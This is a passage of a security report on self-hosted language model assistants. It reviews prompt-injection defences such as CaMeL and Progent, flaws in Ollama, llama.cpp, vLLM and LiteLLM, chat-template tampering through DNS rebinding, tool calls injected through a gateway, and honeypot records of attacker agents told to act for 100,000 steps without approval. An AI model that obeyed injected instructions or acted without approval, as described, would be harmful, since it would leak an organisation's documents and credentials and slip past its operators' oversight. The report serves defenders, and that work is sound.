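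Classifiers also block text that an assistant needs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that require an agent to follow a harmless instruction it finds, such as a request to log in before paying. Two classifiers, one of them PIGuard, reduced task completion to nearly zero. The firm's drive is full of installation manuals and fault reports, which consist largely of instructions. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that some defences appear secure because they suppress text the user wanted processed. A model asked to translate a manual should translate the sentence "close the valve", and a defence that makes it omit the sentence has failed.

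### Keeping instructions and documents apart

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a form could act as a command. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this cannot work inside a language model because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the software around the model has to separate them.

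CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When the engineer asks which seal the firm fitted to a client's pumps and wants the answer e-mailed to the site manager, a privileged model sees only that request. It writes a short program that searches the drive, extracts the name of the seal and sends the e-mail. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved passages and returns the name. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

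A hidden paragraph can still make the quarantined model return the wrong seal, but it cannot add a step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that it could, however, change a value the program uses. If the program takes the site manager's address from a document, planted text could supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore also checks each tool call against policies. One policy might forbid sending contract data to an address that came from a supplier's file.

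Narisetty and colleagues, whose company makes security tools for agents, report the main results from CaMeL's own tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks in simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

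*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an independent rerun with less encouraging results. With the policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. Separating the two models is therefore not enough without the policies. With the checks on, every attack failed, but far fewer tasks were completed.

### What separation costs

How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on whether the privileged model can plan the task before the documents are read. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. Every task in AgentDyn requires this, and CaMeL completed none of them, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival design. CaMeL would suit the pump-seal question, but not a request to do whatever a client asks for in an e-mail, because the steps are in the e-mail.

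*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects this drawback to shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning could help with complicated requests, but no plan can account for a request in an e-mail that hasn't been read yet. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that even simple plans can break over ordinary problems such as a missing file. Letting the agent revise its plan solves that problem but could let outside text influence the new plan. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan against the policies before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the privileged model receives the reason and can write another.

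Progent is easier to add to an existing agent because it leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are allowed. A language model writes the rules and may update them as the task proceeds. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model running on their own server, and it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they disguised the malicious action as a necessary step, to trick the model that writes the rules, only 2.6% succeeded. They caution that this attack may have been weak, but Progent was also the only one of five apparently strong defences to hold against the adapting attacker in Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o mini.

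The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Each task also took about 15 times as many calls to the language model, which would be a noticeable load for a firm with one server. In AgentDyn, Progent's performance also dropped sharply, because the rules were harder to get right with more tools.

Both designs control actions, so neither stops a planted falsehood from appearing in an answer that the engineer reads and believes. Whether an action happens can also reveal information. If a program e-mails the site manager only when a contract price is above some limit, anyone who sees the e-mail arrive learns something about the price. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

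CaMeL also depends on correct labels, which are hard to get on a company's shared drive. Once an employee has saved a supplier's PDF there, it looks like any other internal file. If the software labels everything on the drive as trusted, the policies will treat any attacker's text in the PDF as the firm's own. The same happens if an engineer pastes that text into a question, because CaMeL trusts whatever the user types.

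When a task needs outside text to trigger an action, CaMeL asks the user for approval. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on tasks like this, where the user lets the document determine the action. People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading closely, and in some products the approval step itself does not work. The approval step was a vulnerable component in 10 of the 20 flaws on PromptArmor's list.

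## Reported flaws in the software, hardware and model files

The attacks described so far mostly use the assistant as its developers built it. An attacker can also exploit a programming error or an insecure setting in the software around the model, and may then get the same documents without manipulating the model.

### What a flaw report proves

Researchers who find such an error usually register it in the public catalogue of software flaws, where it receives an identifier beginning with CVE. The entry names the affected versions and often has a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try it.

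For example, an entry published on 6 December 2026 describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, that lets someone without an account read files on the server. OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0, though only one organisation had scored it. On the day of publication, OffSeq had no evidence that a public scanning tool could detect the flaw, that public attack code existed or that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

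A flaw report shows that an attack is possible on certain versions, not that anyone has attacked a real organisation. But the lack of known attacks is weak reassurance, because a victim that kept no logs might never notice an attack. Some flaws also require a setting that many operators never turn on, so a firm's exposure depends on its configuration as well as its version.

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama lets users upload a model file and build a model from it. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, an error in this feature that let anyone who could reach the server copy parts of its memory. Cyera, which sells data security software, reports a severity score of 9.1.

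The error involves GGUF, a common file format for models that run locally. A GGUF file stores the model's weights in arrays and records the dimensions of each array. Ollama multiplied the dimensions to calculate how many numbers to read, such as 27 for a 3 by 3 by 3 array, but never checked whether the file contained that many.

The flaw took effect when Ollama converted a model's numbers to a different precision, which operators do to make the model smaller. The program reads each number from memory and writes a converted copy. Cyera's test file declared a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them. After converting those, Ollama went on to convert whatever came next in memory. At two bytes per number, a million numbers take up about 2 megabytes, or several hundred pages of plain text. Go, the language Ollama is written in, normally stops a program from reading past the end of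 an array, but Ollama's developers had bypassed that protection in this part of the code.

The extra data went into the new model file as if it were weights. Most conversions would have garbled it by discarding some precision, but converting two-byte numbers to four-byte ones loses nothing, so the attacker could recover the original text. The attacker collected the file by using Ollama's feature for uploading models to another server. The attack took three requests and needed no password, because Ollama has no login.

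In Cyera's demonstration, three users were chatting with a model on the server. The stolen memory contained users' prompts, system prompts from other models and environment variables, settings in which administrators often store passwords and keys. At the engineering firm, prompts include passages from the shared drive, so an attacker with no access to the drive could still get a contract clause that an engineer had just asked about. The results of the assistant's tool calls pass through the same memory. The attacker cannot choose a particular document, but can repeat the attack at different times of day.

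Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama proposed a fix on 25 February. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the release of the corrected version, 0.17.1, to the same day. According to Cyera, the fix compares the declared size with the actual size before any conversion. The catalogue entry did not appear until 1 May because MITRE, which administers the catalogue, had not acted on Cyera's request. Cyera eventually turned to another body that can assign numbers.

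The fix was public for 65 days during which operators could not tell from the catalogue that it closed a security hole. Cyera had warned Ollama about this in February. During that time, anyone could have found the error by comparing the old and new source code, and operators who tend to put off routine updates had no reason to hurry.

The Hacker News, a security news site, describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that were still unpatched in May 2026. The updater did not verify who had made an update, and an attacker could trick it into saving a file in the folder of programs that start at login. To use these flaws, the attacker had to control the server from which the updater downloads. The two published accounts give different last affected versions, 0.17.5 and 0.22.0, but both include 0.17.1, the version that fixed Bleeding Llama. Experts advised users to turn off automatic updates,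 which meant installing the next security fix by hand.

### The engine beneath many local products

Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller programs rely on the same inference engine, llama.cpp. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten flaws in it, which they presented at the DEF CON security conference in August. The engine is written in C and C++, languages in which the programmer decides when to release memory. If one part of the program releases memory that another part is still using, the second part may read whatever has replaced the original contents.

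Two of the ten flaws are in llama.cpp's own web server and come from a feature that saves memory. The operator can set the server to unload the model after a period without requests and reload it when the next one arrives. For each request, the server first checks that the model is loaded, then processes the user's text, which takes a while if the text is long, and then uses the model's vocabulary to split the text into tokens. If the server unloads the model in the meantime, it tries to read the vocabulary from memory it has already released.

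By sending other requests at the right moment, an attacker can fill that memory with their own data. Tokarev and Itach succeeded about once in 100 attempts. They could then control which address the program read from, a step towards running their own code on the server. To run that code, they would also have needed to find where the program was in memory and build a convincing fake vocabulary. The two flaws have a severity score of 9.2 under the current scoring rules, but an attacker can't trigger either one remotely on a server that never unloads its model.

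Tokarev and Itach did get their own code to run on Android. The llama.cpp project had published sample code for building phone apps that contained a similar error, and developers copied the sample into dozens of projects. The llama.cpp team replaced the sample in December 2025, but this did not fix the existing copies. A firm that uses such an app would have to ask the app's developer which version of the code it contains.

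The researchers sent their first report in July 2025. The llama.cpp team closed several of the reports without fixing the flaws, and MITRE never assigned catalogue numbers. VulnCheck, a security company that can also assign them, did so in May 2026. On 1 June, the latest version still had five of the ten flaws, including both server flaws. Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for those five.

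Ollama had also been slow to deal with earlier reports. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes seven flaws found between October 2024 and February 2025. Several reports waited months for a first assessment, and some of the fixes were incomplete or unannounced.

### A web page that changes a model's instructions

A model server meant to be reachable only from the user's own computer may still be open to attack through the web browser. Itach and Luz (2026) show this in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* with NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool. NemoClaw runs an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can do to the computer. The agent can use a model that Ollama runs on the same machine.

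Itach and Luz explain that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But Cyera's Bleeding Llama report says that it accepts connections from any network by default, perhaps because installations in containers commonly need that setting. NemoClaw had to use that setting so that the agent could reach Ollama from inside the sandbox.

If one of the firm's engineers has NemoClaw on a workstation, an attacker could reach Ollama on that machine through a technique called DNS rebinding. The engineer opens the attacker's web page, and the browser looks up the page's domain name, gets the address of the attacker's server and loads the page. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS entry to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. When the page sends another request to the same domain, the browser allows it because the name has not changed, but the request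 now goes to Ollama on the workstation.

In 2024, in response to an earlier report of this attack, Ollama's developers made it reject requests addressed to a name that isn't local. But Ollama skips this check when it accepts connections from any network. Its other check compares the site a request comes from with the site it is addressed to. In this attack both are the attacker's domain, so the request passes.

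The web page can then use or delete models, but changing one may do more harm. Itach and Luz found that a hidden system prompt did not work, because the agent sends its own, which takes precedence. They instead changed the chat template, a short piece of text that converts a conversation's messages into the single text the model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. Their altered template added an instruction to every system prompt the agent sent.

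The change lasts through all later conversations, and the model's name and size look the same. In the test, the instruction only made the agent add a marker to its answer, but a real attacker could make the agent recommend a malicious software package or send out files. Filters that look for hidden instructions in documents would not help, because the instruction is not in a document. CaMeL, the design that keeps the planning model away from outside text, would not help either if the planning model used the altered template.

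The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, but the Windows version only displayed a warning. The flaw is now numbered CVE-2026-65105. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August 2026.

### What vLLM's key does not protect

Unlike Ollama, vLLM lets the operator require a key. However, according to its developers' documentation, vLLM's *Security*, the key covers only routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. A route is the part of a web address that selects one of the server's functions. The main routes for chat and embeddings are covered, but others on the same server are not:

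| Route | What it does | Needs the key |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Answers a chat message | yes |
| `/v1/embeddings` | Computes embeddings | yes |
| `/invocations` | Gives access to the same model functions as the `/v1` routes | no |
| `/score`, `/rerank`, `/classify` | Compare or sort texts | no |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | Stop the server from answering, or cancel other users' requests | no |
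| `/update_weights` | Changes the model's weights | no |

A contractor whose computer can reach the server could therefore query the fine-tuned model without a key, and the application's logs would not record it. An optional second interface, which programs can use instead of the web routes, has no login. If the firm spreads one model over several machines, the machines exchange data unencrypted by default.

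This is documented behaviour, so a firm that only watches for new catalogue entries may never learn of it. The vLLM developers recommend putting another program in front of the server to block all routes except those users need.

### Gateways and the keys they hold

According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM gateway gets the keys for each provider, the secrets that decrypt other stored credentials, and every prompt and response that passes through the gateway. Even if a firm runs all its models locally, the attacker would still see its prompts and responses. Many firms also use an outside provider for less sensitive work, and an attacker with that provider's key could run up charges on the firm's account.

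In October 2026, the security company Check Point described two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that anyone with an account could use (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). With CVE-2026-35029, the gateway did not check that a person changing its settings was an administrator, so an ordinary user could make it load a program from elsewhere and run code on the server. With CVE-2026-59823, a user could obtain the keys the gateway uses with AI providers by redirecting its outgoing requests.

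These are some of the LiteLLM flaws that researchers published in 2026:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | any account | control of settings, then of the server | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | any account | provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47101, 47102 and 40217 together | a default account | administrator rights, then control of the server | 1.83.14 |
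| CVE-2026-59822 | network access | a valid session | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | network access | files on the server | 1.103.10 |

PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* cites an earlier advisory that lists 1.83.0 as the fix for the first flaw, so 1.83.9 is the safer choice. Version 1.83.14 came out on 2 May, so the fixes for both of Check Point's flaws were at least five months old when Check Point described them. But a firm that responded in October by upgrading only to 1.83.9 would still have had the other flaws in the table.

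Obsidian Security found the three flaws that work together. Its *Breaking LiteLLM* also shows that an attacker who controls the gateway can insert tool calls into a model's answers. At the engineering firm, the attacker could insert one that e-mails a contract to an outside address. The assistant would send the e-mail because it cannot tell that the tool call did not come from the model. The attack needs no hidden instruction, so a model's resistance to prompt injection does not prevent it.

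*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) explains that CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM, let an attacker open a session with an invented access token. A separate flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server through a feature meant for custom safety filters. Wiz, the security company that found both flaws, has since seen attackers try to exploit LiteLLM on its decoy servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

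Downloading a new version of a program can let an attacker in. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that in October attackers used stolen login tokens to publish malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI and Docker, two of the usual places to download LiteLLM.

### Model files that run code, and files that don't

Some model files, including the malicious uploads to Hugging Face mentioned earlier, run code when a program loads them. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, traditionally saves them with pickle, a general format for storing Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a call that downloads and runs a malicious program as soon as the file is loaded. A scanner can search a pickle file for calls to dangerous functions, but it may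 miss dangerous functions that are not on its list.

Safer model file formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, store data rather than instructions, so loading these files should not run any code. A safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

It can still do so if the program that reads the file has an error, and researchers have repeatedly found such errors. In early 2024, Neil Archibald reported that the library behind llama.cpp did too little checking of GGUF files. According to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the library's developers had patches ready six days later. Hack.lu's 2025 conference talk *Lethal Language Models* describes how a researcher used an error in Ollama's handling of these files to run arbitrary code on the server. In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* listed further errors in llama.cpp, one of which could make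 it read from the wrong part of a file. Bleeding Llama came from the same kind of missing check.

A malicious GGUF file works only on software versions with a particular error, so an update that corrects the error stops it. A malicious pickle file instead uses an intended feature of the format, which lets a file call functions when it is loaded. A firm therefore has to avoid loading pickle files from people it does not trust, or use a loader that refuses to make those calls.

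Neither safetensors nor GGUF guarantees that a model has not been tampered with. A GGUF file usually includes the chat template, and a supplier could publish a popular model with the kind of altered template that Itach and Luz used. This requires no software flaw. A scanner that looks for malicious code would probably pass the file, because the added instruction is an ordinary sentence. An administrator can find the instruction by comparing the template with the one the model's original developer published, which is much easier than looking for tampering in billions of weights.

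A firm that loads only safetensors files may still have other files that can run code. vLLM stores compiled programs and other working files in a cache folder and reloads them without checking whether anyone has changed them. Some of these files are in formats that can run code, so anyone who can write to the folder may be able to take over the server.

### Leaks between users of the same hardware

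A graphics processor has small areas of very fast memory that different programs use in turn. If neither the processor nor its driver software clears them between programs, one program can read what the previous one left there. While a language model is answering, these areas hold intermediate results, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of the answer. Moia and colleagues count data leaked by graphics processors among the threats to real systems. Access to the firm's chat page is not enough for this attack, because the attacker has to run a program on the same processor, as an analyst who shares the graphics server for other work can.

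Anyone who can send requests to the server can attempt a timing attack on the key-value cache, because an answer starts sooner when the server can reuse stored results for the beginning of the prompt. For example, a contractor could try to find out whether the personnel department has asked about a particular colleague by sending the likely beginning of such a question and timing the response.

The vLLM developers cite research in which timing distinguished cached from uncached prompt beginnings of only eight tokens with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker's own request also goes into the cache, so only the first attempt at each guess gives a clear result. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-46570.

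How much an attacker can learn depends on how the server matches prompts. Suppose the secret is a four-digit number and each digit is one token. If the server reused results token by token, the contractor could find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. vLLM reuses results in blocks of several tokens, so a guess has to match a whole block, which makes long unknown text much harder to recover. The order of the prompt also matters, because results are reusable only up to the first difference. If the firm's application puts each user's name before the question, two users' questions will never share results.

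vLLM's remedy is a salt, a secret value that the application attaches to each request. Only requests with the same salt can share results. The salt has to be long and random, because a contractor who could guess the personnel department's salt could carry on as before. Giving every user a separate salt protects them from each other, but the server then has to process the same system prompt again for each of them. The firm could save some of that work by giving each department one salt, if it accepts that colleagues in a department might learn about each other's questions.

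Images and recordings can leak more directly. To save time, an application may give each image an identifier, which vLLM uses to find the image in its cache without examining it. If two users send different images with the same identifier, the server uses the first image for both. For example, if an engineer's drawing has the identifier "drawing-0417" and the application lets a contractor choose identifiers, the contractor could send a different image under that name and receive an answer about the engineer's drawing. Random identifiers prevent this.

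The vLLM developers do not consider salts enough to separate users completely. They recommend running a separate copy of the server for each group that must not see the others' data. At the engineering firm, the personnel department would need its own copy of the model and enough graphics memory to run it.

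## Internet scans, decoy servers and recorded intrusions

An attacker can use most of the flaws above only on a server they can reach, and thousands of model servers accept connections from anywhere on the internet. Scans give a rough count. Researchers have learned what attackers do with such servers mainly from decoy servers and a handful of intrusions into real systems.

### How a local server becomes public

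A port is a number that directs an incoming connection to one program on a computer. Ollama normally uses port 11434, so a scanner can try that port on every public internet address. If a program accepts the connection, the scanner requests the list of installed models, which Ollama returns to anyone in a recognisable format. Moving Ollama to another port does not hide it for long. Censys, a company that scans all 65,535 ports, reports in *Ollama Drama* (2025) that over a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were not on port 11434. Markovic explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that one scanner can also find many products at once, because most AI tools accept requests in the format of OpenAI's service.

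A new Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own computer, as Itach and Luz said and the documentation cited in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirms. An administrator who wants to use the model from a second machine can change this by setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, which makes Ollama accept connections on every network address the computer has. This usually opens the model to colleagues if the computer is in an office behind a router, but to everyone on the internet if it is a rented server with a public address.

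Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can have the same effect even if nobody changes that setting. A container has its own internal network, so the operator has to publish a port, which means connecting a port on the host machine to one inside the container. The example command in Ollama's documentation publishes port 11434 on all the host's addresses. Docker, the most common container software, routes traffic around the rules of ufw, a popular Linux firewall tool, so the administrator may wrongly believe the firewall is blocking the port.

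Gateways can be open from the start. Zenity Labs points out that LiteLLM listens on all addresses by default and requires a key only if the operator has set one. Many operators keep the placeholder key, and attackers try it.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The smallest, in TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*, is an early search by Cisco Talos that found about 1,100. The largest is an estimate that Cyera published with its report on Bleeding Llama. Between them are the scans by Censys and Rapid7, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which is a joint study with Censys, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*:

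| Source | Date | What the number covers | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | one day, all hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | the same day, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | hosts open without a login at the time | 12,269 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | estimate | about 300,000 |
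| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | one day | 7,675 |

SentinelLABS counted a host if it appeared even once in 293 days. About 63,000 (36%) appeared only once, and about 23,000 others appeared more than 100 times and produced 76% of all observations. Scanners usually recognise a machine by its address, and home internet connections change address from time to time, so one computer may count as several hosts. The total of 175,108 is therefore the number of addresses that had an open server at some point, and far fewer were open on any one day.

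Decoy servers also inflate the counts. Censys found that over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one Amazon network offered 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. A real model server has little reason to run dozens of unrelated services. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the total. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 also warned against including likely decoys in such statistics.

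With decoys removed, the one-day counts are 10,600 by Censys and 7,675 by Rapid7, and LeakIX's figure is not much higher. An independent researcher writing as insecurestack reported about 25,000 in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, so even snapshots can differ by a factor of three. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is hard to reconcile with any of these unless it includes many machines that were no longer open.

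Two companies using different methods counted 12,269 servers in February and 7,675 in November, so the drop does not show that operators are closing their servers. The US total fell by 40%, from 1,829 to 1,097, while Germany's fell by 4%, from 1,364 to 1,306. Stricter removal of decoys in the second count could produce this pattern if more of the decoys were in the United States.

An open server may also be of little use to a stranger. When Censys sent two simple questions to the 10,600 hosts, only about 1,500 answered either one. A broader count by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds, and only 2% required a login at the web level, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026).

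### Home computers and company servers

Nobody knows how many of these servers belong to organisations. SentinelLABS classified the hosts it found by the network they were on. In one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. In a broader one, 32% were on telecom and home networks and another 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Up to 19% could not be classified.

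A server's network is a poor guide to its owner, because hobbyists rent cloud servers and companies have offices on ordinary broadband. This weakens LeakIX's description of the servers it found as cloud deployments rather than hobbyists' machines, although four hosting companies (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) accounted for a third of them. Servers on smaller cloud providers tended to stay online and keep a model running, while those on home networks held more models but ran them less often. If the engineering firm exposed its assistant by mistake, it would probably look like the servers on smaller cloud providers, and so would a student's project on a rented machine.

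SentinelLABS also found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and it considers tool access without a login the most severe risk in its data. These hosts offer a model that can write tool calls, but a stranger who reaches only the inference server cannot use the application that carries them out.

### Traces of strangers on more than half of the open servers

A visitor who can reach Ollama can download a model from any address or create a new one, and the result appears in the server's model list under whatever name the visitor chose. Rapid7 read the lists on its 7,675 open servers and found signs of strangers on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. Cornelißen gives the numbers, in which one server can appear more than once:

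| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names such as "beacon", some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare internet address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or throwaway storage sites | 1,721 |
| "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together, probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to system files | 55 |

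A marker doesn't harm the server by itself, but if the server downloads a model from the stranger's address, the stranger learns that it carries out commands and can make outgoing connections, both of which a later attack would need. Some markers left in June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not looked at the list for five months.

The 54.8% figure could be too low, since a visitor who only chats with a model adds nothing to the list, and one who adds a model can delete it afterwards. It could also be slightly too high, since an owner might rename a small model "gpt-4o" so that software written for OpenAI's service will work with it.

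The file paths on the 55 servers come closest to evidence of data theft. They pointed to password files, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings, and on ten servers also to Ollama's private key. The method resembles an attack that exploits Probllama, a flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 only read the lists and did not know which versions the servers ran, so it has no proof that any attempt succeeded. Some could have, since LeakIX estimated in February that roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 servers still ran a vulnerable version.

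Rapid7 also found embedding models on about 2,150 (28%) of the open servers and suspects that many of these support systems that retrieve internal documents. An embedding model alone does not prove this, and the vector store may be on another machine that outsiders cannot reach. Even then, a flaw such as Bleeding Llama could expose document passages included in employees' prompts.

Strangers can also cost the owner money. On 79% of the servers, the list of models included one that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, anyone could use the paid service through the server. Rapid7 did not test this and found no confirmed abuse.

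### What visitors to decoys wanted

The newest decoy data comes from *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), which describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks from late October, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

About three quarters of the requests only checked what was installed and whether it worked. Another 7.5% looked for files that often contain passwords or cloud keys, and 6.4% were attacks on software the decoys weren't running. Only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to write anything. Around 40 requests tried to create a model from a system file such as the Linux password file, and others made the server contact an outside address to confirm that it could. These are the same kinds of traces that Rapid7 found, which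 supports its view that strangers left them.

Some visitors tried to replace the model behind the server. Lenhard points out that this would let them change the model's tool calls, much as an attacker can from a hijacked gateway. Requests that tampered with models or settings made up only 0.7% of the traffic.

GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, had recorded similar scouting a year earlier, with 91,000 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes two campaigns. One made servers connect to the attacker's machine. The other sent trivial questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 model endpoints to identify the models running there. This second campaign sent 80,000 requests in 11 days, according to HackingPassion. The attackers obtained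 a list of servers that respond, and ThaiCERT treats the activity as an early warning.

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions connected to a marketplace that resold access to AI models at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The attackers stole computing power, or access that somebody else had paid for. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a different group, which was looking for MCP servers, programs that connect a model to tools such as file systems and databases. Techzine describes this search as preparation for moving deeper into a victim's network. Pillar's figures don't cover any theft that may have followed.

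### Attack tools that run on other people's models

In 2026, researchers began to catch attackers using exposed models to plan break-ins to other systems. The method does not require a software flaw. The attacker runs an agent on their own computer and configures it to use the model on the exposed server. Because the server keeps no state between requests, the agent sends its full instructions and list of tools each time, and anyone monitoring the server can read them.

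Zenity Labs caught three such operators on its decoys between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character prompt that directed an agent to attack a French auction site, until Zenity's sensors blocked it. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third used LiteLLM with a placeholder key and accidentally revealed a GitHub account, probably their own, in the data sent with each request.

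On 12 June, Sysdig watched someone use the model on an exposed Ollama server for about eight and a half hours to drive an attack tool still in development. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the tool used the model to identify software, match it to known flaws, write attack code and extract passwords from stolen files. Its developer kept adding stages during the session and returned two days later with all of them in place. Every target was on a private practice network, so the developer took only computing power in the sessions that Sysdig saw. Clark does not rule out a legitimate purpose for the tool, but sees none for using someone else's server.

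An agent that Symantec captured over the summer and described in October had a more openly criminal purpose. Its instructions were to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, looking for new targets, breaking in, stealing databases and passwords, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The prompt described reading configuration files and keys as ordinary development work. Markovic reports that a day later the decoy also received a request from a different address to decode what turned out to be a script for installing mining software. The decoy carried out neither request, so these attackers took nothing. Most of the more than 127,000 other requests to it were scouting, attempts to use stolen keys, and searches for configuration files.

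The agents' instructions describe what their operators wanted to steal from other victims. The operators targeted the model server's owner for free computing power that no provider could trace to them or cut off.

### Intrusions into real systems

Decoy servers cannot show what an attacker would find on a working system. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated, each into a different kind of AI software.

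The first victim ran a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from outside. Microsoft believes the intruder combined two flaws to run commands without a login. The intruder copied provider keys, passwords and the master key from the gateway's environment variables. They used another stolen value, the address and password of the gateway's database, to copy records of models and of the keys issued to users. The intruder then prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining, removed other criminals' mining software and installed a login key to get back in later.

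RAGFlow, the second target, is software for running a retrieval system, so this case most resembles the engineering firm's assistant. Several days after what looked like a first probe, the intruder gained the ability to run code inside the application and altered it to send them a copy of any provider's key an administrator entered. They did not install mining software, and Microsoft reports the theft of keys and model settings but not of documents. With that access, the intruder could probably have read documents too.

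In the third case, the intruder got into Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. They read the settings of other containers on the same machine, which often include passwords, and started mining. Later they ran a script that collected more data, at least some of which appeared to be credentials.

The security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on another LiteLLM gateway on 12 June 2026 and investigated. The gateway had permission to use the AI models in Amazon's cloud, but the intruder's only confirmed use of it was for mining (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The next day, somebody tried to use credentials in the cloud account. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that Darktrace could not link this attempt to the mining.

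Operators may have only days to install a patch before attacks begin. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers were exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw on the company's decoy servers within five days of its disclosure. According to eSecurity Planet, Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded attacks on many AI products besides LiteLLM, with results including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

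### Whether anyone has stolen documents this way

There appears to be no public, confirmed case in which an outsider stole an organisation's internal documents through a model it ran itself. Almost all the recorded activity was aimed at computing power and keys. Intruders mined cryptocurrency in three of the four real intrusions above, and collected keys or passwords in three. The decoy servers attracted attackers with the same aims. OffSeq's *LLMjacking* summarises another experiment, which received over 113,000 requests in a month, mainly from attackers who wanted computing power.

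This pattern may partly reflect what criminals prefer. They can sell access to a model or start mining within minutes, on any server, without knowing who owns it. To profit from a pump contract, they have to find it, understand it and know who would pay for it, and an attacker who scans the whole internet has little reason to do this.

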